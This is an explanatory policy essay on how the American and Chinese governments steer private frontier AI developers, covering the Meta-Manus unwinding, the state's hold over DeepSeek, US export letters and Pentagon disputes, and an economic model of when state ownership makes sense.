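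Travel limits help the state keep researchers' knowledge in China, which it can't do just by buying or seizing a company. A DeepSeek engineer can still resign and join a Chinese competitor, but can't easily take that knowledge to OpenAI. However, Bloomberg suggests that the limits may push ambitious engineers to leave China earlier in their careers, presumably before officials consider them important enough to restrict.

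### The Manus order

China's government intervened in Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent for tasks such as research and coding, even though its developer had already left China. The developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan and launched Manus in March 2025. That summer it moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Meta bought the company on December 29 for more than $2 billion. The commerce ministry announced an assessment ten days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. Officials reportedly barred two of the co-founders from leaving China during the investigation.

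On April 27, 2026, China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-sentence decision gave no reasons. It was the first time China had ordered a completed deal unwound under its 2021 security review rules, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The law firm says officials probably chose those rules because export controls and data rules could not reverse a change of ownership, and a competition case would have needed evidence and a published explanation. The order also named the Manus "project" instead of a company, which made Manus's move to Singapore easier to ignore.

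Foreign investors must file for review before gaining control of a business in a sensitive field, including key technologies and important internet services. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that an investor can have control with less than half the shares if it could materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Large minority investments in Chinese AI developers, as well as full takeovers, could therefore need approval. The review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last one.

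Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", but it obeyed China's order to undo it. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the purchase. By September the founders were running the company independently again, though China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reported that its ownership was still unsettled and that Tencent might become the largest shareholder. The state reversed the $2 billion sale without buying any shares, but it could not undo whatever Meta's engineers had learned in the meantime.

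Another departure like this would now be harder. New rules on outbound investment took effect on July 1, and The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* describes them as covering technology and talent of Chinese origin even when the company is incorporated abroad. The State Council approved the rules ten days before the Manus order, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment*, so the order can't have prompted them, although The Next Web's article presents them as a response to Manus.

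### What the state holds over DeepSeek

| Lever | Position at DeepSeek in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registration | DeepSeek must register its chatbot to offer it to the Chinese public |
| Special management share | Not established; state investment doesn't by itself bring a veto or a board seat |
| State investment | About 19% of the money from two rounds, with Liang still in control |
| Chip guidance | Reported, but DeepSeek has followed it only in part |
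| Travel limits | Reported for some leading staff |
| Veto over a foreign sale | Officials could almost certainly use the 2021 rules |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can also investigate AI companies. In September it was reportedly examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, which would have sent Chinese users' data to an American company, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

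### Refusal, courts and visibility

An American developer can refuse its government more safely than a Chinese one can. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, sued and kept nearly all its other business. A company that defies a Chinese security review gets a bad mark in the national credit system, and several agencies may then punish it together, according to CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction*. Two of Manus's founders also reportedly couldn't leave the country. The difference is smaller for formal orders, since Anthropic obeyed the June export order within hours. Chinese companies can sometimes resist informal guidance, as DeepSeek did when it went back to Nvidia.

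Chinese and American courts are most alike in how they treat foreign takeovers. China's Foreign Investment Law makes a security review decision final, which lawyers generally take to rule out a lawsuit. Congress has likewise barred courts from reviewing a president's decision to block a foreign takeover. The United States has undone completed deals too, making a Chinese company sell the dating app Grindr in 2020. But in 2014 a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind President Obama's order to give up its wind farm projects in Oregon. The courts differ much more on other government powers over companies. Judge Lin struck down a defence secretary's designation of Anthropic, and a Chinese company could hardly expect a similar ruling against the defence ministry.

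China's influence over its AI companies is only partly visible. The ByteDance and Alibaba stakes appear in business records, although the rights attached to such shares are often unclear. The travel limits became known only through anonymous sources, and people outside the Chinese government may never learn exactly why it blocked the Manus deal. American officials also work in private, as they did with the export letter to Anthropic and the unpublished framework for reviewing models. But journalists obtained the letter within days, members of Congress questioned the official responsible, and a judge described the Pentagon's emails in a public opinion.

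### State-controlled or commercially free?

Many American analysts regard China's private AI companies as effectively nationalized. They can cite the travel limits, the Manus order and a 2017 law that requires every organization to support the state's intelligence work. On this view, private ownership matters little if a founder can't refuse an order, sell the company abroad or travel without permission.

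The Cairo Review considers that view incomplete and prefers the term "state steering". It argues that the state steers these companies through public computing power, purchasing and technical standards while they compete fiercely with one another. It also finds no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved with the military, as Anthropic and OpenAI are with the Pentagon and American intelligence. But a US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces. Military use of DeepSeek's models wouldn't prove this, because the army could run the public weights without the company's help.

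Steering is the better description of DeepSeek's daily business. Liang told investors repeatedly in May that he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence, and the company releases its model weights for free and uses American chips when Chinese ones don't work well enough. But DeepSeek can make its own decisions only when officials don't see them as matters of national security, and officials alone determine which decisions qualify. In Shleifer and Vishny's terms, private shareholders hold most of the cash-flow rights, while the state can take over the control rights when it considers a decision important enough.

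## Why governments prefer indirect levers

The American and Chinese governments steer their leading AI developers in different ways, but both leave them mostly in private hands. Comparing the American levers helps explain why.

| Lever | Cost to the Treasury | Time to take effect | Who must approve | How it ends | What the state obtains | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in civilian purchasing | The price of the product, as little as $1 in the first year | About 15 months from the 2025 order to the final clause | The president and purchasing officials | Officials rewrite the clause | Terms for the models agencies use | The seller complies on paper or makes a separate version |
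| Military contracts | Up to $200 million per agreement | Months of negotiation | The Pentagon and the seller | Contract ends, though replacing a model is slow | Models inside classified systems | The seller refuses some uses |
| Review before release | Officials' time | Days | The company | At once | An early look and a delay | Companies can't see the standard they have to meet |
| Supply chain risk designation | The cost of replacing the product | Days, then up to 180 more to remove the product | The defence secretary | Officials withdraw it, or a court strikes it down after months | Exclusion of a supplier | The military loses a product it wanted |
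| Export control letter | Almost nothing | The same day | The commerce secretary | After 18 days in the only AI case | A halt to foreign access | Americans and allies lose access too |
| Compulsory orders | The contract price | Untested on AI models | The president, under powers that mostly expire on December 11 | When the company fills the order | Priority, and perhaps wider access | Officials can't specify the model they want |
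| Stakes and golden shares | From nothing (US Steel) to $8.9 billion (Intel) | Months | The company, or Congress if the stake is compulsory | Sale or agreement | Money, votes or vetoes | Officials regulate a company they profit from |
| Full purchase | About $3.45 trillion for Anthropic and OpenAI | Months at least, and longer if a court sets the price | Congress | Over years, as with General Motors | All the votes and profits | Staff leave and the company falls behind |

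The government's fastest forceful levers all stop an activity. The commerce secretary can end foreign sales of a model in an afternoon, but can't use that power to obtain a better model. The government can get work done through contracts or shareholdings, but these usually require the company's agreement or an act of Congress.

### Price, and who pays it

Price is the most obvious reason for a government not to buy frontier AI companies outright. The Atlantic, in a report that Claw Times summarizes, concluded that a full seizure was "in all likelihood not going to happen", because the government would have to compensate the owners of an industry worth trillions.

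The leading AI companies were once cheap enough for the US government to buy. In the spring of 2023, investors valued OpenAI at a little under $30 billion and Anthropic at about $4 billion, which together was less than the government had put into General Motors. It didn't try to buy either one. Governments tend to want a company only once it has become important, and by then investors have bid up its price.

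Price explains even less in China, where no court is likely to make the state pay more than it wants to. The Cairo Review gives two other reasons for China's restraint: officials already have many ways to direct a private developer, and a nationalized one might lose its best researchers and start working mainly to please bureaucrats.

American compensation law gives officials another reason to regulate rather than seize. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay growers for raisins it took from them to support the market price. The Court accepted that a limit on production, for which the government usually owes nothing, might have cost the growers just as much. Similarly, the government would have to pay for an AI model's weights if it seized them, but would normally owe nothing for forbidding their owner to sell access.

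The low costs in the table are only the costs to the government's budget. Shareholders and customers paid for the June shutdown, and no official had to ask Congress for the money. The treasury therefore has a reason to prefer bans even when a purchase would serve the public better.

### Speed and ideology

Officials can move quickly when an existing law lets one of them act alone. In June 2026 Lutnick needed only a letter, while a bill that would have clearly covered remote access to AI models had passed the House but was still in the Senate. But indirect levers can also be slow, and it took 15 months to turn an order on bias into a contract clause. Seizure can be fast if a law already allows it. President Wilson could take over the railways at once in 1917 because Congress had passed such a law the year before. If Congress passed a similar law for AI developers, indirect levers would lose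 much of their speed advantage.

Cheng and Katzke thought in 2024 that nationalization would require a huge ideological shift in the United States, which trusts private competition. That is now a weaker explanation for why the government prefers indirect levers. By April 2026, the US government had become the largest shareholder in Intel and in the rare-earths miner MP Materials, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). The administration had also told defence contractors to stop buying back their shares and to limit their chief executives' pay. American officials are apparently willing for the government to own at least small stakes in companies.

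### What a buyer might break

Samuel Hammond gave Ufberg another reason to doubt that the government would buy an AI company outright, which is that the purchase would probably damage what the government was trying to control. The essay by jhallard explains how this could happen. A leading model attracts users, whose activity provides training data for the next model. Its revenue attracts investors, who pay for chips, and a better coding model helps the developer's own programmers work faster. If the developer falls behind, these advantages shrink and catching up becomes harder.

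Competition could also suffer. In one of jhallard's scenarios, the government gives resources and contracts to a favourite developer. Its rivals give up, and the favourite slows down without competition. The R Street Institute makes a similar argument, citing Alfred Kahn, the economist who helped deregulate American airlines in the 1970s. Kahn wrote that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the existing companies.

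Neither argument clearly favours indirect levers, however. The airlines Kahn wanted to deregulate were private companies. In jhallard's main scenario, the damage begins with a compulsory order, long before the government has any seats on the board. How heavily the government interferes matters in both cases, and it can interfere heavily without owning anything.

The events of 2026 suggest that developers are more resilient than jhallard feared. Anthropic withstood the government's measures well enough to go public in November. But it resisted the Pentagon's demands, so the staff who opposed them had little reason to leave. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a government makes a frontier developer build something its researchers object to.

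### Deniability

If the government owned OpenAI, voters could blame it for everything the company did, including layoffs and dangerous answers. An informal request gives officials some influence while leaving the company formally responsible. By June 2026, according to the Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believed the government expected early access to their models, whether or not any rule required it.

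This explanation fits the GPT-5.6 delay and the unpublished review framework well, but not the measures against Anthropic in February 2026. Trump and Hegseth announced those measures on social media because they evidently wanted people to know who was responsible.

### Wanting only some kinds of control

Cheng and Katzke argue that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the US government wants only certain kinds of control. It cares about hacking, weapons and keeping technology from China, but much less about ordinary commercial products. If they are right, buying a whole company would give officials many decisions they don't want to make.

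*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly argues from the history of nuclear power and space launch that the state ends up controlling the strategic uses of a technology without owning the underlying science. The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because a 1946 law gave the US government ownership of all fissile material in the country, and private companies could not own any until 1964. Although nobody can own physics, fissile material is fairly similar to model weights, since whoever holds it can use it.

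Most American demands in 2026 were narrow, as Cheng and Katzke expected. Officials asked for military uses, limits on foreign users and an early look at new models. The "woke AI" order is an exception because it concerned how models answer ordinary questions. More importantly, officials usually ask for what the law lets them get, so their demands may reflect their legal powers more than their wishes.

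### Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model

In Shleifer and Vishny's 1994 model, ownership doesn't affect how a firm behaves if politicians and managers can bargain freely. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows that ownership can matter even then, because some of the work that determines a service's quality is done before anyone knows what there will be to bargain about, and no contract can list everything that might come up.

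Suppose a government pays a manager a fixed price to provide a basic service, such as running a prison. The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality, and each unit of effort costs the manager 1. Cost cutting saves *c(e)* but reduces quality by *b(e)*. Quality improvements are worth *β(i)*, net of their running costs. Both sides can see the effort and its effects, but neither could prove them in court, so the contract can't reward or forbid them.

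Ownership of the facility matters because the owner can approve changes that the contract doesn't mention. Economists call this power the residual control right. A private owner can cut costs without asking the government, and so ignores the harm to quality. To profit from an improvement, the owner has to persuade the government to pay extra, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally.

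A public employee needs approval for both kinds of change. The government could replace the employee and still carry out part of the idea. Let λ be the share of the gain that the government can't obtain without that employee. The employee bargains for half of this share.

| | What determines the manager's effort | Conditions for the best choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i | c′ − b′ = 1 and β′ = 1 | The right amount of both |
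| Private owner | c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i | c′ = 1 and ½β′ = 1 | Too much cost cutting, too little improvement |
| Public employee | (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 and (λ/2)β′ = 1 | Too little of both |

To illustrate the trade-off, let c(e) = 4√e, β(i) = 4√i and λ = ½, and suppose each dollar saved reduces quality by θ dollars. The next table gives the total value created beyond the basic service.

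| Quality lost per dollar saved (θ) | Ideal | Private ownership | Public ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| $0.50 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| $0.80 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

With these invented numbers, private ownership is better as long as the damage is less than about 63 cents per dollar saved. In the general model, private provision always costs less than public provision, but its quality can be higher or lower.

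Hart and colleagues apply the model to several services. They favour private rubbish collection, since cutting costs does little harm. They also favour private weapons makers, because innovation matters a lot and a contract can set performance requirements. They would keep foreign policy in public hands because its tasks are too unpredictable to specify in a contract, so a private contractor could demand more money whenever the government changed its mind. They think the armed forces should be public too, because a government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason but might have to wait for a private army to break its contract before dismissing it.

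### Which way the model points for AI

Nobody can list in advance all the uses of a general-purpose AI model, so a contract for one will leave many uses undecided. The all-lawful-purposes clause would let the Pentagon decide most of them, while Anthropic's two limits would have kept some of those decisions for Anthropic. The two sides were therefore fighting over residual control rights, although the Pentagon never proposed to buy the company.

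The economic model supports private ownership for developing AI, since innovation matters at least as much in AI as in weapons. The case is weaker than it is for missile makers, however, because it is much easier to write a performance requirement for a missile than for an AI model that has to handle an unfamiliar situation safely. Military use of AI is more like the armed forces, which governments run themselves. Together, these comparisons suggest that private companies should build AI models, while the government holds its own copies and decides how to use them in military operations. The government can arrange this by contract, so the economic model doesn't provide a strong reason for it to buy the developer.

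Public release is a harder case. A developer saves money and time by testing a model less or protecting its weights poorly, and much of the resulting damage could fall on outsiders. Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from cost cutting never exceeds the savings. That assumption fails if a rushed release could cause a catastrophe, and private ownership could then be much worse than in the last row of the example. Regulation might fix this without a change of owner, but only if regulators could define adequate testing and check that it had happened. Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another incomplete contract, so it would have gaps too.

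In the model, if the government can't replace its researchers, λ is close to 1, and as public employees they would have nearly as much reason to improve quality as a private owner would. This slightly surprising result weakens the case against nationalization. But the model assumes that researchers stay and bargain, whereas jhallard expects many of them to leave.

Competition strengthens the case for private provision because a government can drop a supplier that asks too much. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were willing to take its place. A developer far ahead of the others would have the kind of power over the government that Hart and colleagues fear from a private army.

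"The Proper Scope of Government" first assumes that officials serve the public, then relaxes this assumption. Corruption makes privatization less attractive, because a politician can sell a public asset cheaply in return for a bribe. Patronage makes public ownership less attractive, because politicians can use the jobs to reward supporters. In AI, the corresponding danger of public ownership is that the officials who hold the residual control rights might use a model to spy on opponents or flatter themselves.

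*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes weak incentives in public organizations to soft budgets, meaning that managers expect the state to cover their losses, rather than to managers being easy to replace. A nationalized developer with huge computing bills would be an obvious candidate for such support. But a private developer that was too important to fail might also expect a rescue, which would reduce the advantage of private ownership.

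### What the indirect route costs

Some of the people who lost access to Fable and Mythos in June 2026 worked for allied governments. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. They conclude that states without a frontier developer now depend on access that Washington can withdraw within days. Their suggestions include negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing and open-weight models as a backup.

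The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. In July, British and American government testers tried one of them, Kimi K3, on a simulated attack against a corporate network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in six or seven. A foreign government that fears being cut off might still accept a weaker model that nobody can withdraw. The Cairo Review makes the same point about businesses and developers abroad. An American export order could therefore help the Chinese companies that American policy is meant to hold back, although it is too early to say how many customers have switched for this reason.

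Officials are harder to hold accountable when they act through private letters. Just Security argued in June that the Commerce Department could end the speculation about its motives by publicly describing the threat and what Anthropic had to do about it, but the department has not done so. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House staff improvising the decision together. Amazon's reported role is especially awkward because it owns a stake in Anthropic. A government purchase would at least require a vote in Congress, and auditors could examine it afterwards.

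A company also can't easily predict when officials will use a lever against it. Just Security noted that the June order contradicted the administration's promises to leave American AI alone. It added that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may only be able to issue private orders to single companies. Claw Times cites a Washington Post report that the White House forced a researcher out of a Commerce Department job days after he started, apparently because he had worked at Anthropic. If companies and their staff can't tell a safety measure from a grudge, the measure gives them less guidance about how to behave.

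Agencies can also work against one another. The Pentagon excluded Claude as a risk to its systems, but according to the Cairo Review, Anthropic engineers were working on cyber operations against China inside the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department. State ownership would require the agencies to agree on one set of instructions for the company's board, though it wouldn't end their disagreements.

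### Would an alarmed government go further?

The most direct challenge to Cheng and Katzke came from a reader of their essay, who thought their reasons against full nationalization treated AI like a normal technology. In his view, the outcome depends mainly on how worried the US government becomes about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the government became worried enough, he expected it to overcome the economic and legal obstacles and impose full nationalization, or something that looked the same in practice.

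One of the essay's writers said that policymakers were still thinking about ordinary national security, would need perhaps three to five years to become as concerned as AI safety researchers, and would try softer levers in the meantime. Altman said in March 2026 that nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", according to Futurism, though he has an obvious interest in the answer.

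The reader is probably right that money and law would not stop a frightened Congress. In March 2020 Congress approved about $2.2 trillion in pandemic relief within weeks, roughly what Anthropic was worth in early December 2026. Jhallard likewise assumes that the government can rewrite the rules when enough is at stake. Rapid progress would also leave less time for gradual steps. In June 2026 the Cairo Review essay suggested that AI able to improve itself without human help might be less than a year away.

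But an alarmed government wouldn't necessarily want to own a developer. If it feared that nobody could control superintelligence, it would want to stop every company from building it, and a ban or strict chip controls would do that better than buying one company. Ownership is more useful to a government that wants to build superintelligence first and in secret. The forecast therefore depends on what officials fear as well as how afraid they are.

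The 2026 evidence mostly supports Cheng and Katzke. The Mythos model alarmed Washington, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic continued during a war, yet officials responded with letters, exclusions and voluntary reviews. However, few officials seem to have believed that superintelligence was close, so the reader's prediction has not really been tested.

Whether a government is nationalizing AI also depends on the definition. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, export controls and dependence on government purchases as early nationalization, and concludes that it has already begun. One of his examples is the Indian government's reported interest in a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. Under a definition this broad, the alarmed government and the cautious one would both be nationalizing AI,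 and no observation could settle the disagreement.

### What could lead to ownership

Several developments would remove a particular obstacle to ownership or make the indirect levers less useful.

| Development | Why it would favour ownership | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pulls far ahead | The state can't switch to another supplier | The Pentagon has several suppliers |
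| A leading developer fails financially | The price falls | Anthropic is worth nearly $2.2 trillion |
| AI does most of the research | Losing staff does less damage | Developers are working towards this |
| Courts reject the indirect levers | Officials have fewer other ways to act | Courts disagree about the measures against Anthropic and haven't ruled on the June export order |
| War or a disaster frightens Congress | Congress provides money and legal authority | Congress has not authorized a takeover |

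Automated research could matter most in the long run. Jhallard thinks the government may wait until it weakens the researchers' bargaining power, then take control without destroying the company's ability to build new models. Mass unemployment could also lead to nationalization. According to Claw Times, Hammond told The Atlantic that if a handful of AI companies came to run most of the economy, some kind of nationalization would become "potentially imperative". But taxes or non-voting shares could spread the profits without giving officials control.

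China's government might act for slightly different reasons. According to an essay in the Cairo Review, it would probably consider harder measures if an indispensable developer resisted its guidance, if a model caused serious political unrest, or if leading companies moved too much of their computing abroad. It might also consider them in a crisis over Taiwan, or if American developers reached a dangerous capability first. Even then, it would probably tighten licensing and require companies to give it access before formally seizing them.

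Both sides expect governments to use export letters and safety reviews, so more of them would not settle the dispute. A standing law that let the president take possession of an AI developer in an emergency would be much better evidence for the ownership view, especially if Congress also paid for staff who could run one. A general licensing law passed after a serious incident would support Cheng and Katzke's view. Their view would face its hardest test if courts upheld a developer's refusal to do something the government considered vital, and no other company could do it. The government could then accept the refusal, ask Congress for a narrower power to compel the work, or try to buy the company.
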